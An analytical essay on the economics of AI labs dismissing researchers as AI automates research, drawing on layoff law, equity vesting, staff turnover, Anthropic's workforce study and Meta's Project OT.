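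The estimate depends heavily on how much the new model increases revenue. A head start of one month is enough if revenue doubles, but the lab needs almost ten months if revenue rises by only 10%. But even one extra month is a large part of a model's life. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* calculates that GPT-5, which OpenAI replaced after four months, probably didn't earn back its development costs in that time.

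Dismissing a fifth of the 2,000 researchers saves $400 million a year. In Tadepalli's model, with 10 units of AI labor per researcher, the cut also reduces research capacity; how much depends on the share of the work AI can do. If research slows in proportion, a year's progress takes longer, and each day of delay costs about $34 million. A close rival might double that cost by winning customers in the meantime.

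| Share of tasks AI can do | Delay to a year's research | Cost of the delay | Cost with a close rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 45 days | $1.5 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 0.9 | 9 days | $320 million | $640 million |
| 1 | 7 days | $230 million | $460 million |

At 0.7, the lab should keep everyone whether or not it has a rival. At 0.9 and above, it gains by dismissing people if it has no close rival but loses if it has one. The table somewhat overstates the delays because it ignores duplication between parallel projects, but it also leaves out the disruption dismissals would cause. If a round of dismissals halted research for a week, that alone would cost $240 million.

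But a race raises the value of anything that speeds up research, not just people, and $400 million also buys a lot of chips and agents. A racing lab is likely to reinvest what it saves, but whether researchers get any of it still depends on the opportunity-cost test. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race in which labs compete entirely through compute. Each lab divides its compute between research and customers, apart from a fixed effort on safety. In the model, the contest between labs accounts for most of the difference between how they behave when racing and when coordinating. This is consistent with competition driving reinvestment, although the model's sensitivity to competition is set so that racing labs devote half their compute to research.

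### When investors want savings

A lab can reinvest only while it has money or can borrow it. A firm whose spending plans strain its finances may cut jobs, as Oracle, which builds data centers for AI companies, has done. Oracle ended its 2025 fiscal year with $92.6 billion of debt, and by March 2026 was reportedly planning thousands of layoffs as it moved from selling software licenses to renting out computing power, according to Fortune (2026). Its workforce fell by 21,000, or 13%, in the year to May 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI-driven transition* (2026). Oracle attributed the restructuring partly to its own use of AI and partly to performance problems and changes of strategy, so it isn't clear how many jobs AI replaced and how many the company cut to save money.

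Investors can make a modest saving attractive. If a company's shares trade at 20 times its profit, a permanent saving of $400 million adds $8 billion to its market value, provided investors don't expect the cuts to delay the next model. Investors are more likely to believe the cuts won't cause a delay when growth has already slowed. A lab that is still winning customers can point to its revenue instead of making cuts.

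Job cuts do little for a large lab that is running out of cash. Suppose a lab has $10 billion left and loses $20 billion a year, so it can last six months. Dismissing all 2,000 of its researchers at once, without severance pay, would give it about three more weeks. The cuts might still help the lab raise money, because new investors often want to see that managers can control costs.

### How quickly a lab can dismiss people

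American law slows large layoffs by about two months. The federal WARN Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A mass layoff is one that affects 500 or more people at one site, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the staff there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. California sets a lower threshold, applying the rule to any layoff of 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75 employees, according to the state employment department's *Layoff Services WARN*.

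A lab could avoid the delay in two ways. Courts can't stop a layoff under the federal act, so the lab could dismiss people immediately and pay them instead of giving notice. An employer that gives no notice owes each person up to 60 days' pay and benefits, and may owe a fine of $500 a day. The lab could also spread the dismissals out. The federal act adds up smaller layoffs over 90 days, but a lab with 2,000 people at one site could dismiss 49 each month, almost 600 a year, and apparently stay below both thresholds.

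Severance pay is an additional cost. Oracle's restructuring cost it $1.84 billion, or about $88,000 per net job lost. A lab would probably pay more per job, since its staff earn more and it has more reason to part with them on good terms.

Shares matter more than notice for people paid mostly in stock. Employees normally receive their shares in stages, a process called vesting, and traditionally had to wait a year for the first ones, so anyone dismissed before then got none. OpenAI shortened this wait to six months in April 2025 and dropped it in December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), and xAI made a similar change. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the stated aim was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their job before their first shares arrived.

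OpenAI's stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 employees (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). If that figure covers one year and the shares vest evenly, someone dismissed after 11 months now leaves with almost $1.4 million in shares that she would not have received under the old rule. OpenAI therefore saves less than before by dismissing recent recruits, although it still saves whatever hasn't vested.

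If time horizons double every four months, the tasks that AI can complete get about 40% longer during the 60-day notice period. The lab also needs time before giving notice to become confident that its agents can replace people.

### Automation in one year

Suppose automation is complete after 12 months. The lab spends three more months confirming this, then gives all 2,000 researchers two months' notice and three months' severance pay. The first savings arrive in month 17. By the end of the second year, the lab has avoided about $1.2 billion in pay and spent $500 million on severance, for a net saving of about $670 million. Over the same two years, it has spent $80 billion on compute, assuming a steady $40 billion a year. Releasing one model a month earlier would have been worth more than the net saving.

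Starting the layoffs six months sooner would save another $1 billion in pay. But during those months AI can do most but not all of the tasks, and each remaining researcher may be worth several times as much as before. Managers would also have to plan the layoffs while the technology changed every week. In a transition this fast, a lab has little financial reason to hurry, and it would probably turn to payroll only after the race had been decided or money had run short.

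### Automation in ten years

If automation takes a decade, a lab can shrink without dismissing anyone. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire on how many employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The shares were 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people continue to leave at those rates and the company replaces none of them, 1,000 researchers dwindle as follows:

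| Turnover like that at | Share leaving each year | Left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11% | 894 | 572 | 328 |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 883 | 537 | 289 |
| OpenAI | 18% | 819 | 367 | 135 |
| Meta | 20% | 800 | 328 | 107 |

A lab has to dismiss people only if its need for them falls faster than they leave. Shrinking from 1,000 researchers to 100 over ten years means losing about 21% a year, which turnover like Meta's would almost achieve. Doing it in three years means losing 54% a year, faster than at any lab in the table.

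Labs are a long way from shrinking like this. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind has recently hired about two researchers and engineers for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. A lab would have to stop most of its hiring before it began to shrink, so outsiders looking for signs of automation should watch recruitment before layoffs.

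A lab can't rely on turnover to continue, either. If all the labs need fewer researchers at the same time, rivals will stop making offers and more people will stay where they are. If 5% left each year, a lab with 1,000 researchers would still have about 600 after a decade. If it needed only 100, it would have to dismiss the other 500.

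## What AI companies have done with their staff so far

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's internal records to study how its workforce changed as employees handed more work to AI agents. The company had roughly tripled in size in a year, but juniors made up a much smaller share of its technical hires than before.

The records included employment data, logs of AI use, measures of output for different jobs, staff surveys, patterns in internal messages, calendars, and interviewers' scorecards. Wilmers and colleagues also interviewed 17 employees. They think Anthropic may show early what will happen at other companies, because it has rebuilt so much of its work around AI.

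### Fewer juniors

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the share of juniors fell from 27% to 9% among Anthropic's technical hires, and from 21% to 14% among its technical staff. By then, only 6% of the technical jobs it advertised were junior.

The number of juniors on the staff probably still rose. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, adds that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the company because it hired even faster in sales, finance and recruiting. If all these changes cover the same period, a company that began with 1,000 employees would look like this:

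| | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Technical staff | 610 | 1,680 |
| Junior technical staff | 128 | 235 |
| Other technical staff | 482 | 1,445 |

The number of juniors grows by 84%, while the number of more experienced technical staff triples. Junior hiring may still have fallen. For example, if technical hiring doubled from 100 people a month to 200, junior hires would drop from 27 a month to 18. Anthropic would have had to triple its technical hiring to hire as many juniors as before.

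Juniors remained about a quarter of both hires and staff in the company's other departments, which suggests that AI contributed to the shift toward experienced people. If the company had hired more of them only because its fast growth made it better known and more attractive, juniors should have become rarer in those departments too. The timing also points to AI. In January 2026, the teams that used Claude most began to say that they needed fewer juniors because Claude could write code and find bugs. By April, engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority.

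In a survey that month, about a third of the managers of machine-learning teams and a fifth of software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. They presumably meant less than they would have otherwise, since the company was still adding technical staff. Machine-learning managers are closest to research, so AI may be reducing demand for new researchers more than for other engineers.

Hiring managers have also started to put more weight on judgment and the ability to work alone, and less on expertise in a particular technical field. This suits a lab that expects its agents to have the expertise and its people to decide what the agents should do.

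### Six agent-hours for every employee-hour

By August, interactive agents at Anthropic, which employees start and direct, were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organization the ratio was 19 to 1. At that ratio, a researcher who works 40 hours a week would have agents running for 760 hours, equivalent to four or five agents running day and night.

People therefore worked about 5% of the hours spent on Anthropic's research, compared with roughly 24% at OpenAI in the same month. The two labs count hours differently, and how long an AI runs doesn't measure how much it produces, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic has automated more of its research.

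The six hours may also include time when agents were waiting. Wilmers and colleagues exclude waits of more than 30 minutes, which suggests that they count shorter ones. Agents spend 80% of session time waiting for a person. If all of those waits were short enough to count, the agents would have been running for only 1.2 hours per employee-hour. The true figure is probably between 1.2 and 6.

News accounts of the study disagree about when agents' hours first passed employees' hours. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, gives March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, gives May. The two dates probably refer to different sets of agents. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the March date counts both interactive agents and autonomous ones, which run without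 an employee directing them. The interactive agents alone must have passed the employees later, possibly in May, although none of the three accounts links the May date to interactive agents.

If the May date is right for interactive agents, their hours rose from one to six per employee-hour in about three months, doubling roughly every five weeks. That growth is fast but believable, since OpenAI's ratio also rose steeply over the summer.

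### What the agents wait for

Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck on what agents produce. To show how large the problem is, they calculated how long an employee would need to read everything her agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read a week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
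|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Each engineer would need more than ten full-time readers to keep up with this text, so most of it must go unread. Engineers also find it hard to tell which of the agents' requests matter. One compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger.

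An 80% waiting time doesn't show how much Anthropic would gain by hiring more people to answer its agents. Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about automation and safety, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Suppose an engineer runs ten agents and answers the two with the most important work first. The other eight are idle most of the time, but a second engineer who answered them would add much less than the first.

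Employees have responded by putting more effort into managing agents. They write standing instructions for agents, plan work for groups of them, and build dashboards to monitor them. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". It rose from 10% of interactive Claude sessions in the fall of 2025 to 22% in the spring of 2026, and reached 29% among infrastructure staff. The 22% is a share of employees' sessions with Claude, not of their working time, as Bot Mutiny's summary has it. The figure is also fairly rough, because an automatic classifier produced it from 2,000 one-line summaries of chats.

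Meta-work gives people something to do when agents take over their old tasks, but it may not last. One engineer already has an agent that sorts requests from the other agents, and some staff have agents review each other's work. Meetings may be harder to automate. The median employee spends 20% more time in them than a year ago, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more. Some of that increase comes from the company tripling in size.

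### Whether agents raised output

Code submissions per engineer at Anthropic grew about fivefold in six months. The company's models, revenue and workload also changed in those months, so Wilmers and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of coding agents. They compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't yet. Engineers counted as adopters from the first month they used agents at least five times.

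The method compares how much each group's output changed. Suppose engineers who adopt agents go from 20 code submissions a month to 50, while engineers without agents go from 20 to 25. The method treats the second group's increase of 5 as what would have happened anyway, so it attributes 25 of the adopters' 30 extra submissions to adoption. Wilmers and colleagues found a large increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

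The researchers warn that adoption wasn't random. An engineer who is about to start a big coding project has a good reason to try agents that month, and she would have written more code even without them. The 74 engineers who held out are also unusual, since one employee told the researchers that there is constant pressure at the company to use Claude for everything. Some of them may have jobs that involve little coding.

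Wilmers and colleagues checked quality by comparing code that an engineer's agents wrote with code that the same engineer wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed both kinds at similar rates over the next 90 days. That is reassuring, but engineers delete bad code only when they notice it, and they can't read most of what their agents produce.

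Studies at other companies found smaller gains. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft and estimated that those who adopted agents completed 24% more code changes than they would have otherwise. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million pieces of work at 718 firms and found that coding became more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry through to finished software or to employment. Where firms adopted agents, reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent more changes back.

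Five times as much code is therefore unlikely to mean five times as much research. Wilmers and colleagues similarly write that more code needn't be better code or help the business. But a manager who looked only at code submissions might conclude that one engineer could now replace five.

### Moves between departments

Anthropic has moved people whose work Claude took over. A team that wrote short texts for its website, including the greetings on Claude's home page, began using AI to write them in the spring of 2026 and then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees who had been at the company for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in any month of 2026 than in 2025. That could mean a rise from 1% to 1.5% a month, or from 4% to 6%.

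The company also tracks which jobs AI may soon disrupt and gives staff shares, so they gain if automation raises the company's value. Wilmers and colleagues don't think these measures are enough, because none addresses the slowdown in junior hiring, and protecting current employees "will not benefit those not hired to begin with."

Reassigning staff works well at a company growing this fast because it has vacancies to fill. The writers could become prompt writers because Anthropic needed more of them. If agents could also write the prompts and the tests, those jobs would no longer be there for staff to move into.

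For an earlier study, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and conducted 53 interviews. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that AI had made the engineers more productive, but that they worried about losing their skills and jobs. One engineer described coming to work "to put myself out of a job."

For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, much as Raymond and Dillon found at firms that adopted GitHub Copilot. This evidence is weaker than Raymond and Dillon's because companies with embarrassing layoffs may be less willing to discuss jobs with their AI supplier.

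### The Guardian's critics

On October 23 the Guardian published outside researchers' criticism of the workforce study, which Bot Mutiny summarizes. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study reads like the work of a company that wants to sell shares, and that no outside auditor had assessed it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Anthropic released only totals and charts from the study, as noted in a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the results.

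Posada's objection is strongest against the figures that make Claude look most impressive, such as the six-to-one ratio and the fivefold rise in code. The fall in junior hiring could also help sell shares, because it suggests that Claude can replace paid workers. But that figure is a simple count from employment records, which leaves less room for interpretation than a classifier's judgment of what a chat was about, and it brought the company some unwelcome publicity.

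Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University objected to how people talk about AI and jobs in general. Frank's research found that prospects in the jobs most exposed to AI were getting worse before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Companies may be undoing their pandemic hiring, or blaming AI for layoffs they wanted anyway. Neither explanation fits Anthropic, which has been tripling its staff, but a weak job market could still have given Anthropic more experienced engineers to choose from.

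Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it shortsighted to hire fewer beginners and give their work to AI. Hochstein argues that if companies stop hiring junior engineers, there will eventually be no senior ones. That would be a serious problem for a firm that expects to need senior engineers in ten years, but a lab that expects to automate senior engineers' work by 2028 has little reason to worry about it. If the lab is wrong, it will probably try to hire people other companies have trained.

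### The jobs labs advertise

Job advertisements give some idea of where the labs plan to grow. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted the open positions at leading labs in early March 2026, for Epoch AI:

| Share of open positions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
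| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Much of the growth in sales positions was in technical jobs that help customers put AI to use. These grew from 5% to 11% of open positions at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

Labs may still want researchers even if research makes up a small share of their job openings. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development made up 3% of its total, so it was advertising about 700 positions, including about 50 in research. Denain and Hutcheson caution that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. Labs also approach many well-known researchers without advertising. The research share also falls when a company opens hundreds of sales jobs, even if it advertises as many research jobs as before.

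Some of the research openings involved helping to automate research. Anthropic was recruiting staff to build the simulated environments where models learn new skills, including long tasks that resemble real work. OpenAI wanted researchers to develop training methods that rely on simulators and on models practicing against themselves. A lab can need more of these people while its agents still have skills to learn, but very few afterward.

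Anthropic and OpenAI are both much larger than they were. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the accounts for its share sale. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the number as more than 3,500, which is probably an older count. OpenAI has about 4,000, according to Fore's article on its stock pay. None of these figures separates researchers from other staff, so the number of researchers could have fallen without outsiders noticing, but there is no sign that it has. Nolan's figures show both labs hiring several researchers and engineers for every one who leaves.

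Five years after its founding, Anthropic had two to four times as much revenue per employee as Google and Meta had at the same age, in 2003 and 2009. AI may explain some of the difference. But Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute, so it needs far more revenue per employee to cover its costs.

### Meta's Project OT

Meta tried a much more drastic plan, in which AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees and small teams of especially able people would supervise it. Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up the plan, called Project OT (Organisation Transformation), in January 2026 at his compound in Hawaii. Paul (2026) investigated it for Reuters in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, using internal documents and interviews.

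In planning exercises, Meta executives considered cutting many teams by as much as 60%. One human-resources executive expected the layoffs to be at least as large as those of three years earlier, when Meta cut about a quarter of its staff. The layoffs would come in two rounds, in May and November, and Meta would also close vacancies and push out people it considered poor performers.

On the night of May 19, hours before the first round of layoffs, Zuckerberg called off the planning for November. The next day, Meta dismissed 10% of its employees, or about 8,000 people. It moved another 7,000 into AI roles the same week, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). The human-resources executive had expected Meta to cut a quarter of its staff, or about 20,000 people, which is more than twice as many as it dismissed.

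Paul describes several pressures on Zuckerberg at the time. Employees were in open revolt because they believed Meta's AI projects were partly meant to replace them. Some investors were asking what the company had to show for its AI spending. The agents were also disappointing. According to Stan's summary, Meta's own data showed that they produced far more code but few additional features. Reuters couldn't establish which of these pressures, if any, changed Zuckerberg's mind.

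Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priority areas, such as producing training data for AI. Employees moved into that work may be teaching models to do their previous jobs.

Meta develops its own AI models, but most of its roughly 80,000 employees work on other things, such as its social networks and advertising business. The layoffs therefore show what a large technology company was willing to try, not how an AI lab treats its researchers. Meta was paying very large sums to recruit researchers shortly before it planned cuts to other teams.

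### Cuts to pay for compute

A company that dismisses people because agents do their work should be able to keep up its output without them. A company that dismisses people to pay for chips may have to drop some of what they did. Newspapers often call both "AI layoffs", and a company can have more than one motive. Executives may also dismiss people because they expect AI to take over soon. The motives should lead to different outcomes:

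| Why the company cuts staff | What happens to the work | What would stop further cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents already do the work | It continues as before | Agents have taken over all they can |
| It needs money for compute | Some of it ends | New funding or lower spending on chips |
| It expects agents to do the work soon | It suffers until agents improve | Disappointing agents |

Agents probably weren't already doing the work of the people Meta laid off, because Meta's own data showed few extra features. The original plan fits the last row well. Executives made it in January, before they had good evidence that agents could do the work, and dropped the November round when the evidence was poor. The 10% cut that went ahead is harder to classify. Meta gave cutting costs as one of the project's aims and was spending heavily on AI, but that doesn't prove the savings went into chips.

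The savings would at least have been large enough to matter. If each of the 8,000 people cost Meta $400,000 a year, dismissing them would save $3.2 billion a year once severance was paid off. That would rent about 146,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips year-round at $2.50 an hour each. Meta could save this much because it employs many people outside its AI lab. Anthropic would gain much less because its staff costs are small compared with its compute costs.

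Oracle, which has heavy debts, is the clearer example of a company under pressure to pay for compute, though it also partly attributed its job cuts to AI. Outside the industry, Barclays plans to cut about 5,000 jobs, which its executives attribute to gains from AI. The union Unite says the bank is using AI as an excuse. A company may cite AI because agents do the work, because chips cost too much, or because its executives want investors to believe the company is ahead.

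A researcher whose work no agent can do has little to fear from layoffs that follow automation, but a company short of money for chips might dismiss her anyway. Closing her entire project saves her salary and frees the compute she was using.

### What follows for a fully automated lab

None of these companies has fully automated its research, and a lab at Anthropic's stage still has good reason to hire people for the work that AI can't do. Even a lab that would dismiss all its researchers on the day AI could replace them would be hiring now, so Anthropic's growth is very weak evidence of whether it would keep its own.

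The Chinese news site ifeng reports that, in an internal survey, the company's own staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work in four years' time. That is slower than Clark's forecast, though the survey presumably included people in sales and finance. In Tadepalli's model, an extra researcher can still be nearly as valuable as she will ever be when AI can do 75% of the work. So even if the staff are right, the company could still be hiring researchers in 2030.

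The fall in junior hiring is probably more informative, since it shows how a lab responds when its agents *can* do the work. Anthropic mainly recruited fewer people for that work and moved some of those already doing it. It could respond this gently because revenue was growing quickly and other teams needed staff. A lab that automated everything would still have the money, but it would have no vacancies to move people into.

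Meta's plan is better evidence of how executives might behave if they thought agents could do nearly everything. Meta's executives considered cutting teams by 60% based on a forecast, so neither loyalty to staff nor the cost of replacing them ruled out large layoffs. But Meta had much more to gain from a smaller payroll than an AI lab would, and it planned those cuts for its workforce in general. It may have been far more careful with the researchers it had just paid so much to hire.

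The implications for an AI lab also depend on why Zuckerberg stopped. If he stopped mainly because the agents disappointed him, a lab whose agents worked would not have that reason to stop. If he stopped mainly because of the revolt, the outcome at a lab would depend on how much damage its staff could still do by leaving. In May, Meta still needed most of its employees to keep its products running, whereas a fully automated lab could carry on without its researchers.
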